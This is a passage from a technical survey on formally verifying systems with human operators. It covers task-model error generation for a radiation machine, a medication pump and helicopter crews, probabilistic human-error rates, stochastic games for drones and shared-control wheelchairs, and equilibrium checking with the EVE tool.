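1. The patient needs the electron beam. The machine shows its edit screen, and the spreader is out of place.
2. The operator presses X instead of E, which is the one error. The machine moves the spreader into place and sets the beam to X-ray power.
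3. The operator sees the wrong treatment on the screen and presses Up to go back.
4. The operator presses E. The spreader moves out of place, but the beam is still at X-ray power while it prepares to change.
5. The operator confirms the treatment with Enter.
6. The display shows that the beam is ready.
7. The operator presses B, and the beam fires at X-ray power with no spreader.

The operator noticed the slip and corrected it as the procedure requires. The fault is in the machine, which reports that it is ready before the power has changed. Bolton and colleagues fixed this by letting the beam become ready only at the correct power level. The property then held with one error, in a check that took 47.06 seconds and visited 114,708 states. It also held with EMax set to 2, 3 and 4.

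The paper also describes a way to exclude an error, by checking "if this error never happens, the specification holds". The unrepaired machine passes that check when the excluded error is pressing X instead of E. The check has the form A → φ, and here A assumes that the dangerous behaviour never happens.

### Lapses of attention

An interrupted operator may skip a whole activity, not just one key press. In the 2012 method, skipping an activity with five actions takes five errors, so EMax has to be large. *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models* (Bolton and Bass, 2013) instead lets the operator misapply the conditions on activities. Through inattention, the operator may skip an activity that is still needed, repeat it unnecessarily or start it at the wrong moment. Each counts as one error. With this method, the number of states in the benchmarks grew only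 linearly with the number of errors allowed.

The method was applied to a pain-medication pump. A nurse enters a dose, a minimum delay between doses and an hourly limit, and the specification is that the pump never runs with values that differ from the prescription. The specification held when the nurse made no errors. With one error allowed, the nurse could skip changing the delay, accept the wrong value already on the display and start the treatment, violating the specification.

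Bolton and Bass tried two remedies. In one, the pump would not start until someone had reviewed the settings. In the other, the pump stayed the same but the hospital's procedure required a review. Both remedies worked when there was one error but failed when there were two.

In the first two-error counterexamples, the nurse mistook the delay screen for the screen that starts treatment. Bolton and Bass considered this unlikely, so they removed that error and checked again. In the new counterexample for the modified pump, the nurse skipped the delay both when entering the prescription and during the review. For the modified procedure, the nurse skipped the delay and then started treatment without a review. Bolton and Bass found these failures much more plausible and saw no obvious way to prevent them.

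### Errors as broken rules of the task model

The action-level and activity-level methods find different problems. Bolton's 2017 taxonomy combines them by defining an error as a breach of the task model's rules. An activity or action may start, end or restart when it should not, or fail to move on when it should. The operator may also enter or remember a wrong value.

Bolton, Molinaro and Houser (2019), in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior*, built a generator from this taxonomy. With one error allowed, it found the known faults in both the radiation machine and the pump, and confirmed that the repairs worked. The benchmarks again showed linear growth, but checking the repaired pump still took almost three hours and visited 1.2 billion states.

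They also modelled the procedure that Apache helicopter crews follow before firing on a target. The property "the crew never fires on a friendly target" held when the pilot made no errors. The researchers ran a separate check for each activity and action, and found 39 errors that could lead to friendly fire. In one group of errors, the pilot remembers the wrong location, reads it out over the radio and receives clearance for a different target. This matches real incidents involving Apaches. In another case, the pilot fires by mistake, so even allowing only one error does not avoid the problem of the pilot who can always crash.

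### What a limit on errors proves

Let Hₖ be the set of operator strategies that depart from the procedure at most k times, in ways the generator covers. A proof for Hₖ means that any failure in the model needs at least k + 1 such errors. This is useful when a later step can catch an earlier error, as the pump's review does. At the crossing, nothing can catch the error of a pedestrian who crosses instead of waiting, so a car that goes at once is already unsafe for k = 1.

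The proof doesn't show how likely more than k errors are. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and errors at different steps are independent. Two or more errors then occur in about one session in 5,300 if the operator makes an error at one step in a thousand, and in about one session in 59 if the rate is one step in a hundred. The same proof for k = 1 could support very different safety claims depending on the error rate.

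Errors are often not independent. A nurse who doesn't realise that the delay needs changing will probably miss it again in the review. Suppose that nurses fail to change the delay once in a thousand sessions. If the review were independent and equally reliable, they would miss it both times once in a million sessions. If half of those who miss it the first time also miss it in the review, that rises to once in 2,000 sessions.

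The value of k also depends on how the analyst writes the model. Skipping one activity may count as five errors in the 2012 method and one in the 2013 method. A generator cannot produce the error of inserting a bank card the wrong way round unless the task model includes the card's orientation.

Some behaviour falls outside Hₖ for every k. The 2012 method omits Hollnagel's four timing errors. It did find a problem caused by an operator working faster than the machine, but only because the machine's model included the delay in changing power. The 2019 method includes delays in moving from one step to the next, but not their length in seconds. If an error leads the device to a state for which the task model has no next step, the model checker abandons that path. Real operators would try something else, restart or give up, and Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis should include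 such reactions.

These models also omit deliberate departures from the correct procedure. Bolton and Bass model slips, in which people know the procedure but lose track of it, but not mistakes, in which people intentionally do the wrong thing because they misunderstand the task. A limit of k errors also doesn't describe staff who skip a review every day to save time, or someone trying to defeat the system.

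Newer work on security has the same restriction. In *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations*, Quamara and Viganò (2025) generate errors that visitors could make when checking in at an automated reception kiosk, designed for the headquarters of the Italian postal company in Rome. Visitors may skip, add, replace or reorder steps, and the tool changes the kiosk's behaviour to match, because a real kiosk might accept the altered sequence. The security prover Tamarin then searches for violations, such as a visitor getting an entry code without confirming their identity by email. Quamara and Viganò define a human error as an unwanted deviation without a specific goal, and their case study includes no attacker, so it does not cover a visitor who wants to get in under a false name.

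### Deriving errors from goals and beliefs

Task models can generate errors without explaining why operators make them, which is both useful and limiting. Formal cognitive models derive errors from their causes. In the models by Ann Blandford, Paul Curzon and others, which Bolton and colleagues review, these causes include the operator's goals, beliefs about the device and knowledge of how it works, along with the information on its display. For example, after achieving their main goal, people often forget the remaining steps, such as taking their card from a cash machine after taking the money. Psychologists call this a post-completion error.

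Such models can compare novices with experts, and researchers have extended them to cover mental workload, habit and impatience. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) also mentions a driver model that researchers used to design driver-assistance systems. It is based on ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking. A cognitive model shows why an error happens, which helps a designer prevent it. However, it misses any error whose cause the modeller left out, while a generator can include that error without a model of its cause.

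### Putting probabilities on errors

Bolton, Zheng and Kang (2021), in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, replace the limit k with error probabilities. They take these from CREAM, a method that safety engineers use to estimate human reliability. An expert rates nine working conditions, such as the time available, the operator's experience and the quality of the procedures. Each rating is +1 if the condition helps, −1 if it hinders and 0 if it does neither. If S is the sum, the probability of an error is

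**P = 10^(aS² + bS + c + d), or 1 if this is greater than 1.**

The constants depend on whether the person is observing, interpreting, planning or acting. For physical actions, a = 0.0065, b = −0.286, c = 0.4079 and d = −2.412. These values give an error probability of about 0.09 per cent when S = 4, 1 per cent when S = 0 and 18 per cent when S = −4. The expert's ratings can therefore change the result by a factor of almost 200.

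The test case was a cash machine that dispenses the money before it returns the card. Exact model checking ran for more than 24 hours on a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory before running out of memory. The researchers instead sampled 25,000 simulated runs, which took less than a minute but gave an estimate rather than a proof. When the procedure allowed several next steps, the simulation chose among them with equal probability.

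The model predicted that users would leave their card behind in 4.5 per cent of withdrawals, and significantly less often if the machine returned the card first. Experiments on other tasks that encourage post-completion errors have found a rate of about 5 per cent. This agreement is encouraging, but those experiments did not test cash machines, and the researchers chose S = 4 themselves. They also admit that the predicted error rates seem high for such a familiar task.

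*Negative Transfer in Task-based Human Reliability Analysis* (Bolton, Riabova and colleagues, 2023) compares predictions with the results of an earlier experiment in which ten people sorted fruit on a screen using four keys. The experimenters then swapped the keys' functions, so that old habits produced errors.

| | Predicted errors per person | Reported average |
|---|---|---|
| Original keys | 1.8 | 0.7 |
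| Swapped keys | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The paper treats both predictions as accurate, partly because they fall within the range of individual results. But the model predicted an increase of about a quarter, while the reported average more than tripled. The figures for the swapped keys are also inconsistent. The paper gives a range of 2 to 15 errors, and if each of ten people made at least 2 errors and one of them made 15, the average would be at least 3.3.

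Predicting which of two designs causes more errors may be enough to choose between them. Guaranteeing that the probability of failure is at most ε requires accurate absolute error rates, which these results do not yet provide.

The most recent test is Son, Bolton and colleagues' *Validation of a Formal Method for Human Error Rate Prediction* (2025), which used human subjects and the prescription-entry screen of OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system. The original screen had higher error rates than an alternative design, which the researchers urge OpenEMR to adopt.

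## Stochastic games with probabilistic models of operators

An operator's error rates can also help a designer decide what the machine should do. The studies of task models took the machine's program as given. In another line of research, a computer chooses the machine's strategy, and some or all of the operator's behaviour is modelled as random.

### The value of a state

The simplest model of this kind is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) defines an MDP as having a finite set of states and a set of actions for each state. An action leads to the next state at random, with known probabilities, and may have a number attached to it, such as the time it takes. In a turn-based stochastic game, each state belongs to one of the players, who chooses the action there.

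Suppose a drone must get from its base to a site. It can take a 5-minute detour to the site, or fly to a checkpoint in 1 minute. At the checkpoint, an operator sends it on to the site or back to base, and either flight takes 1 minute. The three states are base, checkpoint and site.

The value V(s) of a state is the lowest expected time to the site that the drone can guarantee from there. In states where the drone chooses,

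**V(s) = min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]**

where c is the time the action takes, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(site) is zero. In states where the operator chooses freely, the minimum becomes a maximum, because the drone must allow for the slowest choice.

Value iteration first assigns zero to every state, then applies the formula repeatedly. The table compares an operator who sends the drone back with probability 0.25 with one who may do anything.

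| Round | Base, fixed odds | Checkpoint, fixed odds | Base, free choice | Checkpoint, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.56 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.56 | 1.63 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2.63 | 1.64 | 5 | 6 |
| Limit | 2.67 | 1.67 | 5 | 6 |

The drone should use the checkpoint if the operator chooses with fixed probabilities, but take the detour if the operator may do anything. Without the detour, the values on the right would rise by one every round forever, because the operator could send the drone back every time.

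The covered behaviour H contains a single operator strategy in the first case and every strategy in the second. Value iteration usually only approaches the true values, so a proof needs a variant that bounds the remaining error. Most of the studies below used the model checker PRISM or its extension PRISM-games, which can also look for equilibria when the players have separate goals.

### A drone and its camera operator

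*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche et al., 2015) applies both kinds of model to a drone that surveys a road network. The map has six waypoints to photograph (w1 to w6), joined by roads with nine points (r1 to r9). Some places lie in restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an enemy is more likely to detect the drone.

The drone flies itself, and the operator steers the camera. If a picture is bad, the drone has to loiter for another attempt, which takes 10 time units. Flying from one waypoint to the next takes 60 time units. At the checkpoint waypoints w2, w5 and w6, the operator also picks which road the drone takes next.

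For each picture, the operator's workload is low or high with equal probability. In the main example, the picture is good with probability 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload. These probabilities are higher for more skilled operators. After 10 pictures the operator is tired, and both fall to 70 per cent of their starting values.

In the MDP, the operator also chooses roads at random, with fixed probabilities. The mission is to photograph w1, w2 and w6, starting at w1. The fastest strategy takes about 400 time units on average and makes 0.75 expected visits to restricted zones. Avoiding the zones completely takes at least 1,040 time units. A Pareto curve connects these extremes and consists of strategies for which neither measure can be improved without worsening the other.

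PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* includes the code, so readers can trace these numbers. We can reproduce all three figures by assuming that, at w2, the operator picks r7, the road into a restricted zone, half of the time and each of the other three roads one-sixth of the time.

The drone first flies to w2, which takes 120. From there, r7 leads to w6 in 180, and r9 leads to w6 by way of w1 in 300. If the operator picks either of the other roads, the drone does best to turn back, which takes 120, and let the operator choose again. The expected time T from w2 onwards satisfies

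**T = ½ · 180 + ⅙ · 300 + ⅓ · (120 + T), so T = 270.**

The total is 390, plus a little loitering, and the drone ends up on the restricted road three times in four. To avoid the zone, it must turn back unless the operator picks r9:

**T = ⅙ · 300 + ⅚ · (120 + T), so T = 900.**

That makes 1,020, plus about 20 for loitering. The safe mission is slow mainly because the drone keeps returning to w2 until the operator happens to pick the right road, which takes six attempts on average. If the operator picked r7 on 80 per cent of attempts instead of half, the mission would take about 2,100.

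Loitering matters much less. With the starting accuracy, the operator needs 1.18 pictures per visit on average, which takes less than 2 time units. Even a tired operator needs only about 7 time units. This fits the results Feng and colleagues got when they varied the operator's characteristics. The odds of picking each road changed the trade-off most, and fatigue appeared to matter less than accuracy.

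The computer can also tailor a strategy to a particular operator. The lowest-fuel mission used 8 units of fuel with an operator who always avoids restricted zones and 5 units with one who tends to enter them, but the second mission passed through a restricted zone.

Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators. They invented all the numbers describing operators, choosing values that agree with general trends in human-factors research, such as lower accuracy under stress. The study demonstrates a method, and its results are not predictions about real missions.

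### An operator with full control

Operators may also redirect a drone for reasons that no model anticipates, so Feng and colleagues built a second version as a stochastic game. Only some of the operator's behaviour is free in it:

| Operator's behaviour | MDP | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, fatigue and picture quality | Random | Random |
| Road out of a checkpoint | Random, with fixed odds | Free, unless the operator delegates the choice |
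| Angle of flight at a waypoint | Random, with equal odds | Free |

The angle can put the drone in a restricted zone but doesn't affect flying time, so any large difference in mission time comes from the roads. In the published game code, a tired operator with a high workload always takes a good picture, which looks like a typing error.

An operator with complete control over the choice of road could send the drone round w2, w6 and w5 forever, so that it never covers the whole map. To prevent this, Feng and colleagues added a delegation probability, the chance that the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone. This probability doesn't depend on the map, and a designer could estimate it from training sessions.

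We can see its effect in the three-state example without the detour. If the operator delegates with probability p and otherwise always sends the drone back, the expected time from base is 2/p minutes. This is 4 minutes for p = 0.5 and 20 minutes for p = 0.1, and it grows without bound as p approaches zero.

But for the drone study, Feng and colleagues report an expected time of around 3,500 when the operator delegates nothing. This finite time doesn't fit the endless loop. The loop they describe would not block the shorter mission, since it passes through both w2 and w6. However, the published code allows smaller loops that do block it. If the drone goes to w6 first, the operator can send it to r3, which leads only to w5 or back to w6, and can send it back to r3 from w5. If it goes to w2 first, the operator can pick r5 there and r4 at w5, and the drone never leaves that corner of the map.

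Whichever way the drone starts, the operator can stop it from finishing. According to PRISM's documentation, an expected total of this kind is infinite if the probability of reaching the target is less than 1. The true worst case for the published model is therefore infinite, so 3,500 is not a worst-case guarantee. The calculation may have stopped before the values settled, or Feng and colleagues may have used a slightly different model.

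The picture quality stays random in the game. If the operator could instead reject every picture, they would keep the drone loitering forever, no matter how often they delegated the choice of road.

### Admissible operating regions

A designer can allow a limited range of odds, which Feng and colleagues call an admissible operating region, instead of one fixed set or complete freedom. If an operator has three options, each possible distribution is a point (x, y, z) whose coordinates add up to one, and these points form a triangle. The MDP uses a single point, the unrestricted game uses the entire triangle, and an admissible operating region might be a smaller triangle with corners taken from observed behaviour.

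The game then lets the operator choose among the corners. This covers the whole region, because the expected result for any distribution inside it is a weighted average of the results at the corners and so cannot be worse than the worst of them.

In the three-state example, let q be the probability that the operator sends the drone back. Using the checkpoint takes 2/(1 − q) minutes on average. If q can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, the worst-case average is 3.3 minutes, which is shorter than the 5-minute detour. The detour is the better choice once q can exceed 0.6.

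To improve a disappointing guarantee, Feng and colleagues suggest finding the corner of the region that limits performance, collecting more data on that part of the operator's behaviour, and repeating the analysis with a better region. This focuses data collection where it is most useful, but it may also tempt analysts to keep removing corners until the mission looks good, so the data has to justify each removal.

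### Learning the model from behaviour

Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, started from an existing model of how people steer while walking. A pedestrian on a pavement follows a line of waypoints, avoids obstacles and picks up litter. For each of these tasks, a table learned from behaviour scores a move to the left, straight ahead or to the right, depending on the distance and angle to the nearest relevant object. Adding up the scores, weighted by the importance of each task, gives a total xᵢ for each move i. The probability of the move is then

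**exp(xᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/τ)**

where τ, the temperature, controls how variable people are. In one of their examples the totals are 0.53 for left, 0.66 for straight and 0.30 for right. With τ = 0.05, the pedestrian goes straight 93 per cent of the time. With τ = 0.5, that falls to 44 per cent.

When two objects are equally near, the tables don't determine which one matters. Junges and colleagues left that choice open, so their model of the pedestrian is an MDP. When they added a robot, the model became a stochastic game in which the robot must allow for each tie being broken either way. H then contains every pedestrian who follows the learned probabilities, however they break ties.

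The learned pedestrians were not very lifelike. On a 20-by-20 grid, most needed more than 30 steps to reach the other side because they weaved. Many were also likely to walk off the edge. Junges and colleagues attribute the weaving to the scoring, which rewards reaching a waypoint but doesn't penalise walking in circles. The method was also slow. A game on an 8-by-8 grid had 16 million states and took 20 hours to build and 3 hours to check.

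For robot navigation, the most serious gap is that they had no suitable data on how people react to a moving robot. They assumed the pedestrian either ignores the robot or treats it as a stationary obstacle, although the dining hall experiment showed how much navigation depends on people making room.

### Sharing control with a learned operator

In shared control, the machine can partly correct what the person does. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, consider a wheelchair that must reach the exit of a room without hitting a robot vacuum cleaner. The person's commands and the computer's are both random strategies, σ_h and σ_a, and the wheelchair follows a mixture:

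**σ(s, a) = b(s) · σ_h(s, a) + (1 − b(s)) · σ_a(s, a)**

The weight b(s) is small in states where the person's commands would probably lead to failure. Five people steered the wheelchair in a simulation, and three people, possibly including some of the same ones, flew a simulated surveillance drone. The researchers estimated each person's strategy from recordings of these sessions by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals that would explain the observed behaviour. The algorithm then finds the mixture that changes the person's strategy as little as possible while meeting the specification with the required probability.

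The proof covers the estimated strategy. If the real person behaves differently, the mixture changes, but only in proportion to b(s). Suppose b(s) is 0.1 and the model predicts that the person steers towards the vacuum cleaner 20 per cent of the time. If they always do so, the probability of that command rises by 8 percentage points rather than 80. This limits the harm from a bad estimate in states where the designer expected trouble, but gives little protection in states where the designer wrongly trusted the person.

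### People who eventually stop interfering

*Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (Muvvala, Wells and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot arm that arranges blocks while a person also moves them. Modelling the person as purely random ignores that people have aims, but if the person is modelled as an unrestricted opponent who gets one move for each of the robot's, they can undo everything the robot does.

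Earlier work limited the total number of interventions. With a limit of 30, the robot would assume after the 30th that the person had finished, although someone who has interfered 30 times seems quite likely to do so again. Muvvala and colleagues instead let the person choose freely, but with a 5 per cent chance in each state that they stop interfering for good. They chose this figure for the benchmark rather than measuring it. If that chance applies at every human turn, the person has 20 turns on average and a 1 per cent chance of still interfering after 90. The robot can then complete its task without ever assuming that a particular intervention was the last.

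The same paper describes a physical game of noughts and crosses in which both players may accidentally put a piece in the wrong square. The robot chose moves that made the human's mistakes more likely to help the robot. A robot meant to assist its operator should not do this, but computing a strategy against an opponent does not rule it out.

A weaker assumption, familiar from reactive synthesis, is fairness, which means that people never permanently avoid an option that keeps coming up. *Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards* (Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the opponent is fair with probability 1. It studies games in which the system collects rewards and the opponent tries to keep the total low. In its version of the drone study, the drone earns rewards for photographing new waypoints, and fairness rules out an operator who demands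 another picture forever.

Castro and colleagues give a polynomial-time test of whether fairness is enough to make a game end. The test replaces fair choices with random ones, as in the algorithm for computing assumptions, and checks whether the game then ends with probability 1 whatever the system does. If so, every state has a definite value, and both players have optimal strategies that need neither memory nor randomness.

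These results apply when the fair player is minimising the total, and Castro and colleagues warn that they may fail with the roles reversed. An operator who delays a drone is maximising the total time. In the three-state example without the detour, an operator who sends the drone on with probability 0.001 at each visit is fair. The drone arrives with probability 1 but takes 2,000 minutes on average, and a fair operator with a smaller probability would delay it even longer. A delegation probability limits the delay, whereas fairness only guarantees that the drone eventually arrives.

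### Intervals from sample sizes

Interval MDPs give a range for each probability instead of a single number. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe robust checking for these models, which requires the specification to hold for every combination of probabilities within the ranges. The result resembles an admissible operating region whose size can be determined statistically.

If an operator made n independent decisions and took some option in a fraction q̂ of them, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true probability within

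**q̂ ± √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )**

with confidence at least 1 − δ. Suppose the operator in the three-state example sent the drone back in 100 of 400 decisions. At 95 per cent confidence, q is 0.25 ± 0.07, and the expected time through the checkpoint is at most 2.9 minutes. With 10 out of 40, the interval is ± 0.21 and the bound rises to 3.7 minutes.

A model with many probabilities needs wider intervals. If it has 100 probabilities, each with its own 95 per cent interval, several of the intervals could easily be wrong. To be 95 per cent confident in all of them at once, the designer can divide δ by 100, which widens an interval based on 400 decisions from ± 0.07 to ± 0.10.

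Estimating the rate of rare errors takes more data. If an operator makes no errors in n independent decisions, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 error-free decisions of each kind in the model.

Cubuktepe and colleagues use the same inequality to calculate that 1,060 demonstrations would put the estimated probability of success within 0.05 of the true one, with 99 per cent confidence. But the calculation requires independent samples, and successive commands from one person in one session are probably related. A thousand commands from one person also provide little information about anyone else. If one operator in five has a dangerous habit, there is a 33 per cent chance that a random group of five includes nobody with it, and a 51 per cent chance for a group of three.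 For a system that many people will use, the number of operators in the data can therefore matter more than the number of decisions. Even a large sample covers only how operators behaved before the new system was introduced.

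## Checking what holds when every player is rational

A model that includes people's goals might predict how they will adapt to a new system, which records of past behaviour cannot show. *Rational Verification: From Model Checking to Equilibrium Checking* (Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of eBay auctions, which end at a fixed time. Many bidders wait until the last moment to bid, a habit known as sniping. An ordinary model check would show only that sniping is one of the things bidders could do. Rational verification checks only the runs that arise when every player responds sensibly to the others.

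### Three questions about equilibria

In the standard set-up, each player has a goal written as a temporal formula. Players prefer any run that satisfies their goal to any run that doesn't, and have no other preferences. A strategy is a finite machine without randomness. It picks a move according to its internal state, then changes state according to what all the players just did. "Wait three seconds, then go" needs four states. One machine per player determines a single run, which eventually starts repeating. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, note that players with LTL goals could not achieve more with unlimited memory.

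A verifier can then put three questions about a game and a property φ:

- **Non-emptiness:** does the game have a Nash equilibrium?
- **E-Nash:** does φ hold in at least one equilibrium?
- **A-Nash:** does φ hold in every equilibrium?

With the payoffs in the crossing example, the one-shot game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the car goes and the pedestrian waits, and in the other, the pedestrian goes and the car waits. "Never a crash" holds in both, so it passes E-Nash and A-Nash. "The car crosses first" holds in only one, so it passes E-Nash and fails A-Nash. If the players may randomise, the game has a third equilibrium, in which they sometimes crash.

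A-Nash answers yes to every property if the game has no equilibrium. Suppose one player wants both to make the same choice and the other wants the choices to differ. Whoever is losing would always rather switch, so without randomness the game has no equilibrium, and even the property that everyone crashes holds in "every equilibrium". A verifier who gets a yes from A-Nash should therefore also check non-emptiness, meaning that at least one equilibrium exists.

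E-Nash can be just as misleading on its own. Wooldridge and colleagues describe two computers that share files. At each step, each computer tries either to upload or to download, and a download succeeds only if the other computer is uploading. Each computer's goal is to download successfully again and again. Taking turns is an equilibrium in which both succeed. If both try to download forever, neither ever succeeds, but this is also an equilibrium because neither would gain by uploading alone.

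### Finding an equilibrium by looking for punishments

Searching through all strategies is impossible, because there are infinitely many. EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment built by Gutierrez and colleagues, searches for a run instead, and checks whether threats could hold the players to it. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, set out the method in four steps:

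1. Guess which players achieve their goals.
2. For each remaining player, find the punishment states, from which the others can together stop that player from ever succeeding.
3. Delete every state outside these sets, and every combination of moves from which a losing player could escape to such a state by changing only their own move.
4. Search what is left for a run that satisfies φ and the winners' goals.

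If the search succeeds, the run comes from an equilibrium. Each player follows it as long as the others do, and if someone deviates, the rest switch to punishing that player forever. No player gains by deviating, because winners already meet their goals and the punishment stops losers from meeting theirs. If the search fails for every guess, no equilibrium satisfies φ. To answer A-Nash, EVE looks for an equilibrium that violates φ and, if it finds one, returns its strategies as a counterexample.

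We can apply this to the crossing example played over time, where each player's goal is to get across. We first guess that only the car succeeds. The undecided state is a punishment state for the pedestrian, because the car can go at once, and the pedestrian must then wait or crash. Step 3 deletes every move in which the car waits, because the pedestrian could cross during that second. The search then finds the run in which the car goes at once and the pedestrian waits. If we instead guess that only the pedestrian succeeds, the search finds the run in which the pedestrian goes at once and the car waits.

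If the guess is instead that nobody succeeds, only the combination where both go survives step 3, so the immediate crash is also an equilibrium. Waiting would not help the car, because the pedestrian would get across and the car's goal would still fail. Since this equilibrium contains a crash, "never a crash" fails A-Nash with these goals.

The problem is that the goals count a crash and a polite wait as equally bad. The original payoffs distinguish these outcomes, and a version of the method for mean-payoff goals can use those payoffs. In a mean-payoff game, each state has a number for each player, and a player's payoff is the long-run average of these numbers. The crossing can be modeled this way because its final states repeat forever, so each player's long-run average equals the payoff in the table.

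The method now computes punishment values instead of punishment states. A punishment value is the highest payoff a player can get from a state when all the others try to keep it low. In the undecided state it is 1 for each side, because the other can go at once. A run can come from an equilibrium only if no deviation leads a player to a state with a punishment value above that player's payoff on the run. This rules out the crash, where either side could get 1 instead of −100 by waiting. It also rules out delay. If the car waits a second before going first, the pedestrian gets 1 but could have had 3 by going in that second. In the two runs that remain, one side goes at once while the other waits, so both "never a crash" and "eventually across" pass A-Nash.

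The threats behind an equilibrium need not be sensible, as the scheduler and device driver example showed. Players may even have to ruin their own chances of reaching their goals to punish someone. Nash equilibrium allows this because the punishment never happens if everyone follows their equilibrium strategy.

### What EVE can handle

EVE translates each LTL goal into an automaton and combines the automata with the game. In the combined game, each state has a number for each player, and a player succeeds if the smallest of their numbers that recurs forever is even. EVE then finds the punishment states by solving two-sided games of this type, called parity games. The punishers don't need to remember how play reached a state, because only the numbers that recur forever determine who wins.

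Gutierrez and colleagues tested EVE on two examples from distributed computing. In the gossip example, servers alternate between serving clients and exchanging updates. In the replica example, processes vote on which of them may change a shared piece of data. Each run had a two-hour limit.

| Example | Players | States | Transitions | Non-emptiness | E-Nash | A-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
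| Gossip | 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.4 s | 3.5 s | 1.4 s |
| Gossip | 6 | 64 | 729 | 17 s | 634 s | 336 s |
| Gossip | 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 4,697 s | over 2 h | over 2 h |
| Replica | 8 | 9 | 1,280 | 167 s | 486 s | 747 s |

These systems are small, but EVE was the fastest tool on the larger ones. On the gossip example with seven players, it settled non-emptiness in 203 seconds. PRALINE, an older tool, took 5,156 seconds, and MCMAS, a general model checker for systems with several agents, timed out. EVE's lead was larger on E-Nash and A-Nash, partly because the other tools don't support these questions directly, so the researchers had to add two extra players to each game to express them.

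In a third example, which is closer to traffic, two robots start at opposite corners of a grid with obstacles, and each has the goal of reaching the other's corner. Neither may stand still. In one 4-by-4 layout, each robot has a pair of free squares where it can move back and forth until the other has passed, and the game has an equilibrium in which both arrive without a collision. In another layout, one robot has no such pair, and no equilibrium gets both robots across without a collision. On random layouts, the average time to check E-Nash with "never a collision" rose from 1.6 seconds on a 4-by-4 grid to 22.5 seconds on a 5-by-5 grid. The larger games had only about twice as many states, but each coordinate needed three bits instead of two, which made the formula for "same square" longer.

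EVE also found an equilibrium in a three-player game where PRALINE and MCMAS found none. In EVE, strategies can depend on the moves players make, while in the other tools they depend only on the resulting states. Players who see only states may be unable to tell who deviated, and so whom to punish. Anyone verifying a system that includes people therefore has to know what each person can observe.

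### Why the type of goal matters so much

The 2022 paper by Gutierrez and colleagues compares the difficulty of E-Nash for different goals and properties:

| Players' goals | Property φ | Difficulty of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for any fixed number of players |
| Mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
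| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

The first row is hard because E-Nash includes reactive synthesis as a special case, a connection that Abate and colleagues also draw. In a game where one player wants φ and the other wants ¬φ, if φ holds in some equilibrium, the second player cannot break φ by switching strategy, so the first player's strategy enforces it. Conversely, a strategy that enforces φ forms an equilibrium with any strategy the second player chooses. An algorithm for E-Nash therefore also solves synthesis, which takes doubly exponential time for LTL.

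GR(1) goals need less computation. In this work they contain only recurring conditions, in the form "if these things keep happening, those things keep happening". Two counters can track such a goal, one stepping through the "if" conditions and the other through the rest. The game combined with these counters stays small, and finding the punishment states takes polynomial time. If φ is an LTL formula, the last step is ordinary LTL model checking, which accounts for the PSPACE result. If φ is also in GR(1), that step becomes easy too for a fixed number of players. The running time still grows exponentially with the number of players, partly because n players have 2ⁿ possible sets of winners. All the goals and properties used for the crossing above can be written in GR(1). The crossing's final states last forever, so "eventually across" means the same as "across again and again".

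For mean-payoff goals, the procedure guesses each player's threshold from the punishment values. If φ is in GR(1), linear programs can then check whether a suitable run exists. Each program has one variable per transition, which represents how often the repeating part of the run uses that transition. This check takes polynomial time, so the problem is in NP for GR(1) properties. An LTL property again adds the complexity of LTL model checking.

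Checking strategies that someone has already written down is much easier. For LTL goals, deciding whether given strategies, represented as machines, form an equilibrium is PSPACE-complete, no harder than model checking, because the verifier only has to check whether each player has a better run while the other machines stay fixed. When players cannot see the whole state and there are more than two of them, even non-emptiness (whether any equilibrium exists) is undecidable.

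### Binding agreements

A Nash equilibrium rules out only profitable deviations by single players. The two computers that both keep trying to download would do better if they agreed to take turns. *Cooperative concurrent games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) extends rational verification to players who can make binding agreements. It replaces equilibria with the core, the set of outcomes from which no group of players can profitably deviate together. In the paper's main definition, a deviation counts only if every member of the group gains no matter what the remaining players do.

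When goals are yes-or-no, alternating-time temporal logic can express whether an outcome is in the core. An outcome is in the core if ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is false for every group C of players who miss their goals, where ψ means that everyone in C succeeds and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ means that C can enforce ψ. Endless downloading is not in the core, because the two computers can together enforce both goals. Two prisoners who can make a binding agreement will not both confess for the same reason, although they have numerical payoffs instead of goals.

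The core is never empty for LTL goals, as Abate and colleagues report. Suppose a largest possible group that can enforce all its members' goals does so. If some of the players who still lose could also enforce their goals, the two groups together would form a larger such group, contradicting the assumption that the first was the largest. This argument relies on winners having nothing more to gain, so it does not cover numerical payoffs.

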